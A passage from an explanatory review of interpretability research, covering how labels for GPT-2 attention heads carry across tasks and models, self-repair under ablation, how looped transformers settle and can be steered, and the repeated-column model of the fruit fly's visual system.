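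Wang and colleagues established this by changing separately the two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. The difference between the scores of the right and wrong names was close to

difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is an unrelated name, and −1 if it is the other name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. When both signals were reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

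The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with the positions changed had at least 88% of the effect of changing the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. So in this task, induction heads do much the same job as duplicate-token heads, despite their different attention patterns, rather than the job they are known for.

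Tests on random tokens can also miss a head. One of the duplicate-token heads attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name but doesn't stand out when the repeated tokens are random. Someone who relied on the random-token test would have left it out of the circuit.

### The same heads on other tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They then gave the model a different task, in which the prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. The heads that had copied the right name also copied the right colour. Of the 32 heads that mattered for either task, 25 mattered for both, compared with about two expected by chance.

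This is the best evidence that an explanation of particular heads can carry over to a new task, but Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy. The overlap was much smaller on two less similar tasks. Only 4 of the 18 components used to predict a plausible end year for a war also appeared in the colour circuit. For naming capital cities, 4 of the 16 components did, all of them mover heads.

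Even on the colour task, the mover heads relied on different heads than in the names task, where inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong answer. "Content gatherer" heads instead directed them towards the right answer by passing on which object the question is about. The inhibition heads were still active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and patching them *improved* the result slightly.

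GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, though it always named one of the three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. This intervention requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical repair, but it shows that the connection from the inhibition heads to the mover heads still works on a task where the model doesn't make good use of it. When the researchers intervened on only the inhibition heads, accuracy reached 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the account from the names task predicts.

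Larger models reused fewer individual heads across tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the important heads in both models were still mover heads. A model with more heads seems to have more of each type, so it can use the same type on a new task without reusing the same heads.

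Limited evidence from outside the GPT-2 family supports the same conclusion. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads on symbolic problems and found that they also had an effect on the same problems written in ordinary language. However, both versions ask for a yes or no, so the shared heads may only help produce that kind of answer. The paper advises against assuming either that heads are reused in a new setting or that they are not.

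### One head explained across ordinary text

The negative name movers were puzzling because they lowered the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function, which they call *copy suppression*.

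1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes the head lower that same token's score more than almost any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's direct output except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, measured against a baseline that replaces the whole output with its average. They can't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly, but few language model components have been explained so fully across ordinary text.

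This result favours the unit view, since one description covers most of what the head does. The same description explains why the head acts against induction. On a repeated sequence, earlier heads predict the next token by copying it, and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction. "Negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" were two names for one behaviour that researchers had seen in different tests.

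Yet the label "negative mover" did not carry over fully from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads attend to the right name and lower its score, which hurts performance on the task. In GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1 also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, but it attends to the repeated wrong name, which makes it the most important head for getting the answer right.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

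*In-context learning* usually means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. For instance, a model shown ten words with their opposites can supply the opposite of an eleventh. Many researchers thought induction heads were the main mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs seem to represent the task itself. Averaging each head's output over prompts for one task, then adding up the averages, gives a vector that can make a model perform the task even when the examples in its prompt are useless.

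To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer learn the task from them. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer:

score = p(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − p(right answer, without)

The 12 models tested had between 70 million and 7 billion weights. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score, and in the other five, only 5–15% of the induction heads were. But the scores are related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of the heads in its model.

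That relation had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. In models with more than a billion weights, sparing the ones that were also function-vector heads made the loss about the same as for random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. The two types mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

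Function-vector heads are identified by their effect on learning from examples, and induction heads by their attention to random tokens, so function-vector heads had an advantage on this test. Yin and Steinhardt reduced that advantage by scoring heads on some tasks and measuring accuracy on others. Induction heads mattered more by another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Earlier researchers had called this in-context learning too, which explains much of the disagreement.

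A head's label can also go out of date while the model is still training. In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

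Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may take on additional work without giving up induction, which would also lower their induction scores. They think this less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal. Removing induction heads *during* training would more directly test whether function-vector heads need them to develop.

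### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, expecting the circuit to fail. The difference between the names' scores fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

This compensation is called *self-repair*. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right token's score with the fall in that score after the head was removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, even when they removed a single head. It was usually partial, though removing a head sometimes raised the right token's score. The amount varied so much from token to token that an average is a poor guide to any one case.

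Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors networks with backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. When they disabled one attention layer, a slightly later one contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

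Self-repair has several causes, and some involve no backup. Before the final readout, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream. Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removal shortens the stream by 2%. The new score is 14.5 / 0.98, or about 14.8, so it falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5 even if no other component changes. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but warn that this figure is rough.

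Later components may also have been cancelling part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression works this way, because removing the copying leaves less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the names task to the two negative heads.

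The backup name movers do take over work. They normally attend less to a name that an earlier head has already copied, and more when that head is gone. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also move names in ordinary text with no head removed, and that they start to do so in the names task if given the residual stream that the regular name movers receive. "Backup" therefore describes when these heads act in one task more than it describes a separate type of head. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and one mainly copies the wrong name.

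An ablation thus measures the head's contribution combined with the network's response to losing it. Ablating two heads that do exactly the same thing can give different results if later components can replace only one of them. This matters more for ranking heads or deciding borderline cases than for finding the main parts of a circuit, since self-repair is usually incomplete and a few heads tend to be far more important than the rest. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the rescaling fixed during an ablation and not setting a head's output to zero, because that disturbs the length of the stream most.

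Cancellation may be more common in newer models than in GPT-2, where researchers worked out many of the head types. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which neighbouring layers write, on a scale from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would rarely score more than 0.03 away from zero. Each layer therefore partly reverses what the previous one wrote, even when nothing has been removed from the model. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so an explanation modelled on it would not include the possibility that the next layer in Llama 3 undoes part of what a head writes.

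### What carries over with a label

A head's basic operation, such as copying or suppressing whatever it attends to, is the most dependable part of its explanation. Mover heads copied both names and colours, and head 10.7 suppressed what it attended to across ordinary text. The attention pattern is nearly as dependable when it follows a simple rule, such as attending to the token after an earlier match, but less so when other heads direct it, as they do for mover heads. The pattern can also change during training.

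Findings about where a head gets its inputs only sometimes hold in other models or tasks. Induction heads in GPT-2 small relied on previous-token heads, as the two-layer model had suggested, but different heads controlled the mover heads in different tasks. Findings about a head's importance and its effect on the answer carried over least well. Induction heads mattered for learning from examples in a very small model but hardly at all in larger ones, and in the names task the useful information they output was a position.

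This is close to the wiring view's prediction that a head's label indicates how it behaves in a new model but not what role it plays there. Researchers who identify a mover head in a new model can reasonably expect it to copy, but they still have to find out which heads direct it and whether later parts of the model depend on its output.

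## When every copy has exactly the same weights

A looped transformer uses the same weights on every pass through its shared block. If an explanation of one copy ever carries over to the others, it should here.

### How a looped transformer is built

Most looped language models have three parts. A few opening layers, the *prelude*, convert the tokens into a first internal representation. The shared block then runs several times, and each loop takes the previous loop's output as its input. A few closing layers, the *coda*, turn the result into a prediction. Many designs also feed the prelude's output back in at the start of every loop, so the original text stays available however often the block has run. This is *input injection*. If e is the prelude's output and h(t) is the residual stream after t loops, then

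h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

where F is the same function every time.

Most of what researchers know about the inside of such language models comes from four that Blayney and colleagues compared.

| Model | Opening, shared and closing layers | Usual number of loops in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes |
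| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes |

Huginn stores the weights of eight layers but runs 132, because four shared layers run 32 times each and the other four run once. The retrofitted Llama started as an ordinary model, and its developers later trained some of its layers to loop.

The same block can still act differently on each loop because its input changes. Suppose a prompt lists the links 3→11, 11→6 and 6→2, and the residual stream currently encodes node 3. A head that attends to the link starting at the current node will read 3→11 and write 11. On the next loop, the same head builds its query from 11, so it attends to 11→6 and writes 6. One rule describes both loops. But the state could also contain a signal that selects between rules, as an instruction determines whether a processor adds or compares. In that case, a description of the block's behavior on one loop might be wrong for the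 next.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove that a looped block with fixed weights can carry out the successive steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Attention fetches the symbols the machine needs, the MLP looks up the next action in the machine's table of rules, and the result becomes the input to the next loop. Someone who knew the table would understand the block completely, but would usually still have to run the machine to find out how it ends. Zhou and Lu chose the weights by hand and assumed that the right data were already in memory, so their proof doesn't show whether training would produce such a block.

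### Settling into a cycle

Blayney and colleagues found that the state settles down over repeated loops in most of the trained models. If the block reaches a fixed point, so that its output equals its input, then every layer inside it also reaches a fixed point, usually a different one, and receives and produces the same thing on every loop. For example, the first layer of a three-layer block might turn state X into Y, the second Y into Z, and the third Z back into X. Blayney and colleagues also proved that the attention patterns have to settle along with the state, because the change in a layer's pattern between two loops is at most a constant times the change in its input.

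To test for this, the researchers ran the models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each layer's output was from its value on the last loop. Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama converged quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. A few tokens never reach a fixed point, but follow a longer orbit or drift slowly in one direction. In Huginn, this happened for about 0.02% of tokens, or 0.14% when a long set of instructions came first. Both figures depend on thresholds the researchers chose by eye.

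Blayney and colleagues then looked at the work of individual layers. Ordinary models carry out different stages of processing at different depths, and the looped models mostly repeat a similar sequence of stages within every loop. Ouro was trained to loop from the start, yet its attention spreads over earlier tokens much as it does in the Llama family. Parcae resembles a version of itself trained with a single loop. In the retrofitted Llama, the prelude and coda handle the first and last stages, and the block cycles through the middle ones. Huginn does not resemble any ordinary model in the comparison, which they attribute to its design, because it rescales the residual stream at every layer.

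An explanation of a layer should therefore carry over to the same layer on a later loop, once the state has settled, but not to the next layer in the block. Huginn's four shared layers each have their own weights, and looping does not make them alike. The measures of these stages are also coarse, because a layer can spread its attention equally widely on two loops and still move different information.

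Ouro has no coda, so every loop has to end in a form that the final readout can use. The early layers of the next loop then partly undo this. Logit-lens accuracy falls at the start of each later loop and recovers by the end. The drafts do improve from loop to loop. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, read a prediction from the state after the first loop and pushed the final prediction further away from it:

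new scores = final scores + ω × (final scores − first-loop scores)

Making ω larger when the model was less certain raised a 2.6-billion-weight Ouro model's share of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 61.88% to 73.33%. If the loops did unrelated work, there would be little reason to expect the difference between the first and last loops to point towards better answers. The result favours the idea that each loop refines a draft, but it doesn't show how.

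### Why some models settle and others drift

Blayney and colleagues partly explain the difference with an equation from Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, the paper that introduced the model of that name. It splits a loop into three parts:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state passes directly into the next loop, B adds the input again, and R contains everything nonlinear, including attention and the MLPs.

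The behaviour is easy to work out if we omit R. Suppose the state is a single number, and each loop multiplies it by *a* and adds 1. If *a* is 0.5 and the state starts at 0, it goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, halving its distance from 2 each time. If *a* is 1, the state goes to 1, 2, 3 and never settles. If *a* is 1.1, it grows faster and faster. For a matrix, the equivalent of *a* is the *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In the long run, the slowest-fading part of a disturbance shrinks by this factor on each loop. The linear system settles from every starting state only if the spectral radius is below 1. Without input injection, the old state passes through unchanged, so the radius is exactly 1.

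The radius is 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. Parcae's design forces it below 1. The analysis doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn, because both rescale the residual stream, so the equation doesn't describe them. Even where it applies, the analysis ignores R, which does nearly all the interesting computation, so a radius below 1 doesn't guarantee that the full model settles.

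Experiments support the condition better than the algebra does. Prairie and colleagues found that training runs that broke down had learned a radius of 1 or more, while successful runs stayed below 1. Training worked at all five learning rates they tried when the radius was constrained, but only at the lowest when it wasn't. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which a single number replaced A, using at most 16 loops. When that number was 0.25, the model kept its stages and predicted just as well far beyond 16 loops. When it was 1, the residual stream kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse. The larger models fit this pattern. Ouro deteriorates when run for more loops than in training, while Huginn stays level or improves.

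### How far one loop gets

A model that has settled into a fixed point does the same thing on every further loop, but this may be because it has finished. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, point out that at a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing and neighbouring loops look identical, however the model got there. They trained 64 small looped models and examined the 50 that solved enough problems for the test. Skipping one loop never turned a correct answer into a wrong one in any of them, although some failed completely on longer inputs and others succeeded. Evidence that a model works by repeating one step therefore has to come from the early loops, not from similarity between late ones.

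To study the early loops, Zhang and colleagues used a task with a right answer at every position. The input is a series of rearrangements of a few objects, and at each position the model must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They recorded the first loop at which each answer became final. In the models that learned the task, the solved part of the series grew by a steady number of positions per loop, and the number of loops available during training determined this rate.

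| Loops allowed in training, for a series of length n | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

This is the best case for the unit view among looped models. Someone who has measured the speed on short series can divide a longer one's length by that speed to estimate how many loops it needs. Extra loops also helped, up to a point. For series of 32 rearrangements, one group of models got 69% of positions right with the eight loops they had used in training at that length, 97% with 16 loops, and 78% with 48. Looping itself does not set the speed, though, since models of the same design learned steps eight times as large when they had an eighth of the loops.

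Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, found similar flexibility in a model trained to follow links between nodes. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, gives a starting node, and asks which node comes a certain number of steps later. They trained simple classifiers to detect each intermediate node in the residual stream, although the model's own training had never rewarded it for representing these nodes. On walks of eight steps, a two-layer block with 16 loops usually advanced about one step per loop. A four-layer block with eight loops needed about two loops for the first step and later took two steps in one loop. An eight-layer block with four loops had to fit several steps into each loop.

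The models also depended on these intermediate states. Sesodia and colleagues replaced the state in the middle of a walk with the state from another walk on the same cycle. In two of three models, a replacement from the second loop onwards made the model finish the other walk every time. In the third, the replacement had this effect only from the sixth loop onwards. The state is not the only thing that differs between loops, because the block also receives a learned vector that marks the loop number.

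In both sets of experiments, each model could still have had one typical step size. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that step size can vary within a single model, even though every loop uses the same weights. They trained two-layer blocks on walks of exactly eight steps, rewarding only the final answer, and applied the final readout after every loop. In an eight-loop model, the answer advanced one node per loop on some walks and two on others. In a six-loop model, it advanced at an irregular speed. When the researchers ran extra loops on the walks shown in the paper, the answer eventually stopped moving.

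The readout may exaggerate this irregularity. Sesodia and colleagues found that a model's own readout followed every step in only one training run for each number of loops, even where their classifiers could detect the steps in most runs. A two-node jump might therefore be two smaller steps, one of which did not appear in the readout. Wu and colleagues had to change the state and keep the block unchanged to establish that the state controls how far the block moves.

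### Steering a frozen block

Wu and colleagues took a model that had finished an eight-step walk in six loops and froze its weights. They then inserted a trainable linear map J before one additional loop:

h(7) = F(J(h(6)))

They trained one version of J to make the block advance one more node, and another to make it advance two. J changes the vector at each token position separately, so only the frozen block can look up a link elsewhere in the prompt. On new graphs, the block advanced one node 48.2% of the time without J and 99.6% of the time with the first version. With the second version, it advanced two nodes 98.2% of the time.

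Changing the input alone can therefore switch the block between two jobs. To find out how, Wu and colleagues used activation patching on attention. They copied a head's attention pattern, which determines where the head reads, from one run into another while keeping the second run's values.

Suppose the first run is at node C, which leads to D. The second run is at node A, which leads to B, but its prompt also links C to E. If a head in the second run uses the first run's pattern, it should read the entry for C and find E, an answer neither run would otherwise give. The answer was E in 77.8% of cases. When the researchers instead transferred the head's whole output from the first run, the answer was D in 80.9% of cases.

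They next exchanged attention patterns between the one-step and two-step runs. Patterns from the two-step run raised the share of two-step answers in the one-step run from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse exchange raised one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Attention therefore accounts for much of the choice, but other parts of the state must matter too, because the patterns alone don't reproduce the full effect of J. The result may be unusually clear because Wu and colleagues picked three models whose readouts had already shown both speeds.

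A similar test worked in a version of Ouro with 2.6 billion weights, lightly fine-tuned on stories about a letter passing from person to person. On 256 questions about eight transfers, twice as many as in the fine-tuning, the model got none right without steering and 251 right with it. Copying over only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run gave 248 right answers.

J seems to select from what the block has already learned. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models that differed only in whether training also rewarded the right node after every loop. In the models rewarded after every loop, a map for one step worked 100% of the time and a map for two steps only 13.2%. In the models rewarded only for the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. If J computed the steps itself, how the frozen block was trained should have mattered much less.

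Steering also becomes less accurate with repeated use. Using the one-step map twice in a row reached the right node 93.6% of the time, but after a third use, on a separate set of graphs, accuracy was only 56.3%. If each use succeeded independently 99.6% of the time, three uses would still succeed 98.8% of the time. Accuracy for mixed sequences of one-step and two-step maps fell to 10.1% after eight uses. Each steered loop apparently leaves a state slightly unlike those on which J was trained, and the differences build up. Training maps for repeated use only delayed the drop in accuracy. In a separate set of models, such maps were right 97.42% of the time on loops 9–16, within their training range, and 35.11% of the time on loops 17–32.

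These experiments confirm, for walks on graphs, the wiring view's prediction that what earlier loops wrote determines the block's job. The unit view holds in a weaker form, because the jobs are closely related and a short list covers them. The block advances by a number of nodes that depends on the state, rather than always by one. To predict what it does in a particular loop, one also has to know how to read the state.

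### What separate weights add

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, tested whether one block run six times, with the same weights each time, performs as well as six different blocks. They trained models of equal width on the same text. In the table, *reasoning primitives* are small exercises such as copying words or working out c from "a=3, b=8, c=a". Closed-book questions test facts the model has to remember. All scores are percentages.

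| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Reasoning primitives | Closed-book questions | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 4 | 4 | 16.58 | 10.41 | 2.19 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 4 | 24 | 33.84 | 15.10 | 3.35 |
| 12 layers | 12 | 12 | 35.42 | 17.30 | 5.42 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 12 | 24 | 41.22 | 15.31 | 3.32 |
| 4 opening layers, 4 looped 4 times, 4 closing | 12 | 24 | 39.88 | 17.00 | 6.91 |
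| 24 separate layers | 24 | 24 | 34.62 | 18.60 | 13.61 |

Looping four layers six times doubled their score on the reasoning primitives and nearly matched 24 separate layers, with a sixth of the layer weights. The looped model did clearly worse at recalling facts, as expected if facts take up space in the weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced Ouro, reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments. Ouro matched models several times its size, which the paper attributes to using knowledge better, not to storing more of it.

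But looped models match separate layers on only some reasoning tests. On mathematical word problems, the looped four-layer model scored 3.35, while the model with separate layers scored 13.61. In a smaller family of models, four layers looped eight times scored 17.00 on the reasoning primitives, compared with 30.04 for 32 separate layers. Kapl and colleagues did not tune the training settings for looping, which may account for some of the gap.

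Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the cost of sharing. They trained 116 models that ran the same number of layers but looped a shared block one, two, four or eight times, and fitted a formula in which a looped model predicts text as well as an ordinary one with

N(once) + r^φ × N(shared)

weights. Here r is the number of loops, and the two N's count the weights outside and inside the shared block. If φ were 1, every loop would be worth a new block. If it were 0, extra loops would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, so four loops are worth about 4^0.46, or 1.9, different blocks. A model with 410 million weights that loops four times predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but costs as much to train as one with a billion.

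The value of φ depends on how the model is built and trained. It fell to 0.38 when training adjusted the weights using only the last few loops, and rose to 0.65 when several parallel residual streams connected the loops. Part of the disadvantage of sharing weights therefore comes from current methods.

Relaxing the restriction slightly is another way to measure what identical weights prevent. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) kept one set of main weights but gave each loop its own small correction to them. In models with 300 million weights, the corrections barely helped with two loops but clearly helped with four or eight, although they added only 1.1–4.3% more weights. So specialization between loops seems to become more useful as the number of loops grows. Doubling the number of separate layers was still better for about the same training compute,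 but it added 51.4% more weights. Ekbote and colleagues did not examine what the corrected loops do differently, which someone would need to know to apply an explanation of one loop to another.

Sharing weights can help a model learn to follow walks around a cycle, where the same rule applies at every step. Sesodia and colleagues compared a four-layer block looped eight times with a model that had 32 separate layers. At the learning rate they normally used for looped models, the looped model learned the task in all five training runs, and the model with separate layers learned it in none. At a lower rate, the model with separate layers succeeded in four runs out of five, so it can represent a solution but finds it less reliably. Its solution also looked different from the looped model's. In the successful models with separate layers that the researchers examined, none of the later nodes on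 the walk was detectable in the first 25 layers, and then all of them appeared within a few layers near the top. An explanation of the looped model would be wrong for the model with separate layers, even though the two give the same answers.

### Copies that start identical and then diverge

*Depth-grown* models are a middle case. Their developers train a shallow model, copy some of its middle layers to make it deeper, continue training, and repeat until it reaches full depth. Each copy starts with the original's weights but then learns separately. This is roughly how Hawkins imagines the neocortex expanding, except that the copies in these models also inherit what the original has learned.

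Kapl and colleagues examined two methods of growing a model. MIDAS copies the middle block of four layers, while LIDAS copies the four layers at the exact middle of the stack. The finished models have 24 separate layers, like the ordinary model in the table, and need about 80% of its training compute. MIDAS scored 40.88 on the reasoning primitives and LIDAS 48.02, compared with 34.62 for the ordinary model, and neither lost much on remembered facts. LIDAS also did better on mathematical word problems, scoring 18.18 against 13.61. Copying seems to give training a useful starting point, and letting the copies diverge afterwards avoids the loss of storage that comes with looping.

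The copies still show signs of the block they came from. In the LIDAS model, the size of attention's contribution to the residual stream rises and falls every four layers, as it does in a model that loops a four-layer block. In both LIDAS and the looped model with separate opening and closing layers, one layer in every four also depends on the output of most earlier layers. Kapl and colleagues take these shared patterns as evidence that growing and looping lead to the same kind of repeated computation. The patterns suggest a similar division of labour within each group of four layers, but two layers can contribute equally strongly while computing different things.

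The models differ more clearly when layers are swapped. Swapping even one layer in the middle of the fully looped model did much more damage than the same change in the grown model or the ordinary one. The looped model with its own opening and closing layers was about as robust as the grown and ordinary models. The fully looped model is probably more fragile because its only four layers have to do everything, including the opening and closing work that is most sensitive to reordering in ordinary models.

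Kapl and colleagues also repeated a middle block of four layers in the finished models, without retraining. In the grown models, this raised accuracy on a word-copying task, at best about doubling it, and most of the gain came from the first repetition. The ordinary model rarely benefited. This may help explain why experiments on repeating trained layers disagree so much, since the way a model was trained affects whether its layers can use their own output.

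## Repeated columns in brains

A looped transformer reuses one set of weights, but a brain has to grow each copy of a circuit separately, so researchers have to measure how alike the copies are. In the fruit fly's visual system, the copies are alike enough that a model made by repeating one local wiring diagram 721 times correctly predicted many responses recorded in real flies. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the mammalian cortex has a standard local wiring diagram.

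### Tiling the fly's visual system

A fruit fly's eye has roughly 700–900 lenses in a hexagonal grid. The *optic lobe* behind it contains a matching grid of columns, one for each lens, so neighbouring columns process neighbouring points in the visual field. Many types of neuron occur once in every column.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the pathways in the optic lobe that detect motion. They used electron microscope reconstructions, which show which neurons connect and how many synapses, or contact points, each connection has. They combined these into one local wiring diagram and tiled it over 721 columns. The number of synapses between two neurons in the model depends only on their types and on the distance and direction between their columns. Convolutional networks share weights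 across space in the same way. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

Every neuron follows the same simple equation:

τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest + Σ α σ N f(V_j) + light

V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage, and τ determines how slowly it responds. The sum runs over all neurons j that connect to it. For each of them, N is the number of synapses, σ is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits, α is the strength of a single synapse, and f replaces negative voltages with zero. The last term applies only to the light-sensitive cells. N came from the microscope data, and σ came from evidence about neurotransmitters, with guesses for a few types. Training only had to find τ and V_rest for each type of neuron and α for each connected pair of types, 734 numbers in total.

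Lappalainen and colleagues also calculated how many numbers training would have had to find with less knowledge of the circuit.

| Assumption added at each step | Numbers left to find |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| All columns have the same wiring and cell properties | 3.0 million |
| Connections reach at most five columns | 385,000 |
| Only pairs of types with observed connections are linked | 55,000 |
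| A connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses | 734 |

Assuming that all columns are alike divides the number of unknowns by 721, the number of columns, but leaves three million. The other assumptions, which mostly come from the measured wiring, divide that by more than 4,000. Knowing the wiring within and between neighbouring columns therefore narrowed down the model more than knowing that the columns repeat.

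The training task was to estimate how fast and in which direction each part of a scene is moving, in clips from the computer-animated film *Sintel*. A second, ordinary network turned the model's activity into this estimate. It received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion on its own. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. They used no recordings of neural activity to build or train any version.

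For 32 of the cell types, physiologists know whether the cells respond more strongly when light gets brighter or dimmer. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted which of the well-studied neurons respond to motion in a particular direction, namely T4 and T5. T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes that prefer different directions.

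### What the fly model needed

Models with the measured wiring but *random* values for the 734 numbers also predicted preferences for brightening or dimming accurately, so the 32 correct predictions are less impressive than they look. This is probably because every inhibitory connection turns a response to brightening into a response to dimming, so the signs of the connections along a path largely determine the preference at its end. But the random models predicted direction selectivity poorly, so predicting it well required training on the task.

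Training could not make up for missing wiring either. Models that started with only the connections between cell *types* predicted neural activity poorly. Adding the connections between individual cells made it possible to predict which neurons are selective for direction, but predicting the preferred direction correctly also required the synapse counts. Lappalainen and colleagues could treat the four subtypes of T4 as one type without any loss, and likewise for T5. But when they merged all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another, the predictions were about as poor as with random values.

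The connections between columns matter so much because no single column can detect which way something is moving. A bright edge brightens each point it crosses, whichever side it came from. In the model, a T4 neuron that responds most strongly to upward motion receives fast excitation from its own column and slower inhibition from columns above it. An edge moving up reaches the neuron's own column first, so the excitation takes effect before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the upper columns first, so their delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and cancels much of it. Experiments on real T4 neurons support this mechanism.

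So this mechanism operates between units, as the wiring view expects. But an explanation of one place in the eye applies to the whole eye, because the connections between columns repeat along with the columns, as regularly as in a crystal.

Even the wiring and the task together did not fully determine the mechanism. For the upward-preferring T4 neurons, the 50 trained models fell into three groups. In one group these neurons correctly preferred upward motion, in another they preferred downward, and in the third they had no preference. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the upward and downward groups differed by less than 0.4%. In the downward group, two types of neuron that inhibit T4 had swapped roles. Picking the group that matched recordings from T4 was enough to get both of those types right as well.

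Lappalainen and colleagues also had to know what the circuit is for. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, an advantage nobody has with an unfamiliar brain area. Jonas and Kording also had the complete wiring in their microprocessor study, but the standard analyses used no hypothesis about what the chip was computing.

The method should work best on circuits with few connections. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They pretended to know only which neurons were connected, trained a new network with the same connections, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed but 0.38 when 80% did, because a network with more connections can do the task in more ways. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above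 0.9 in all cases.

### How regular the fly's columns are

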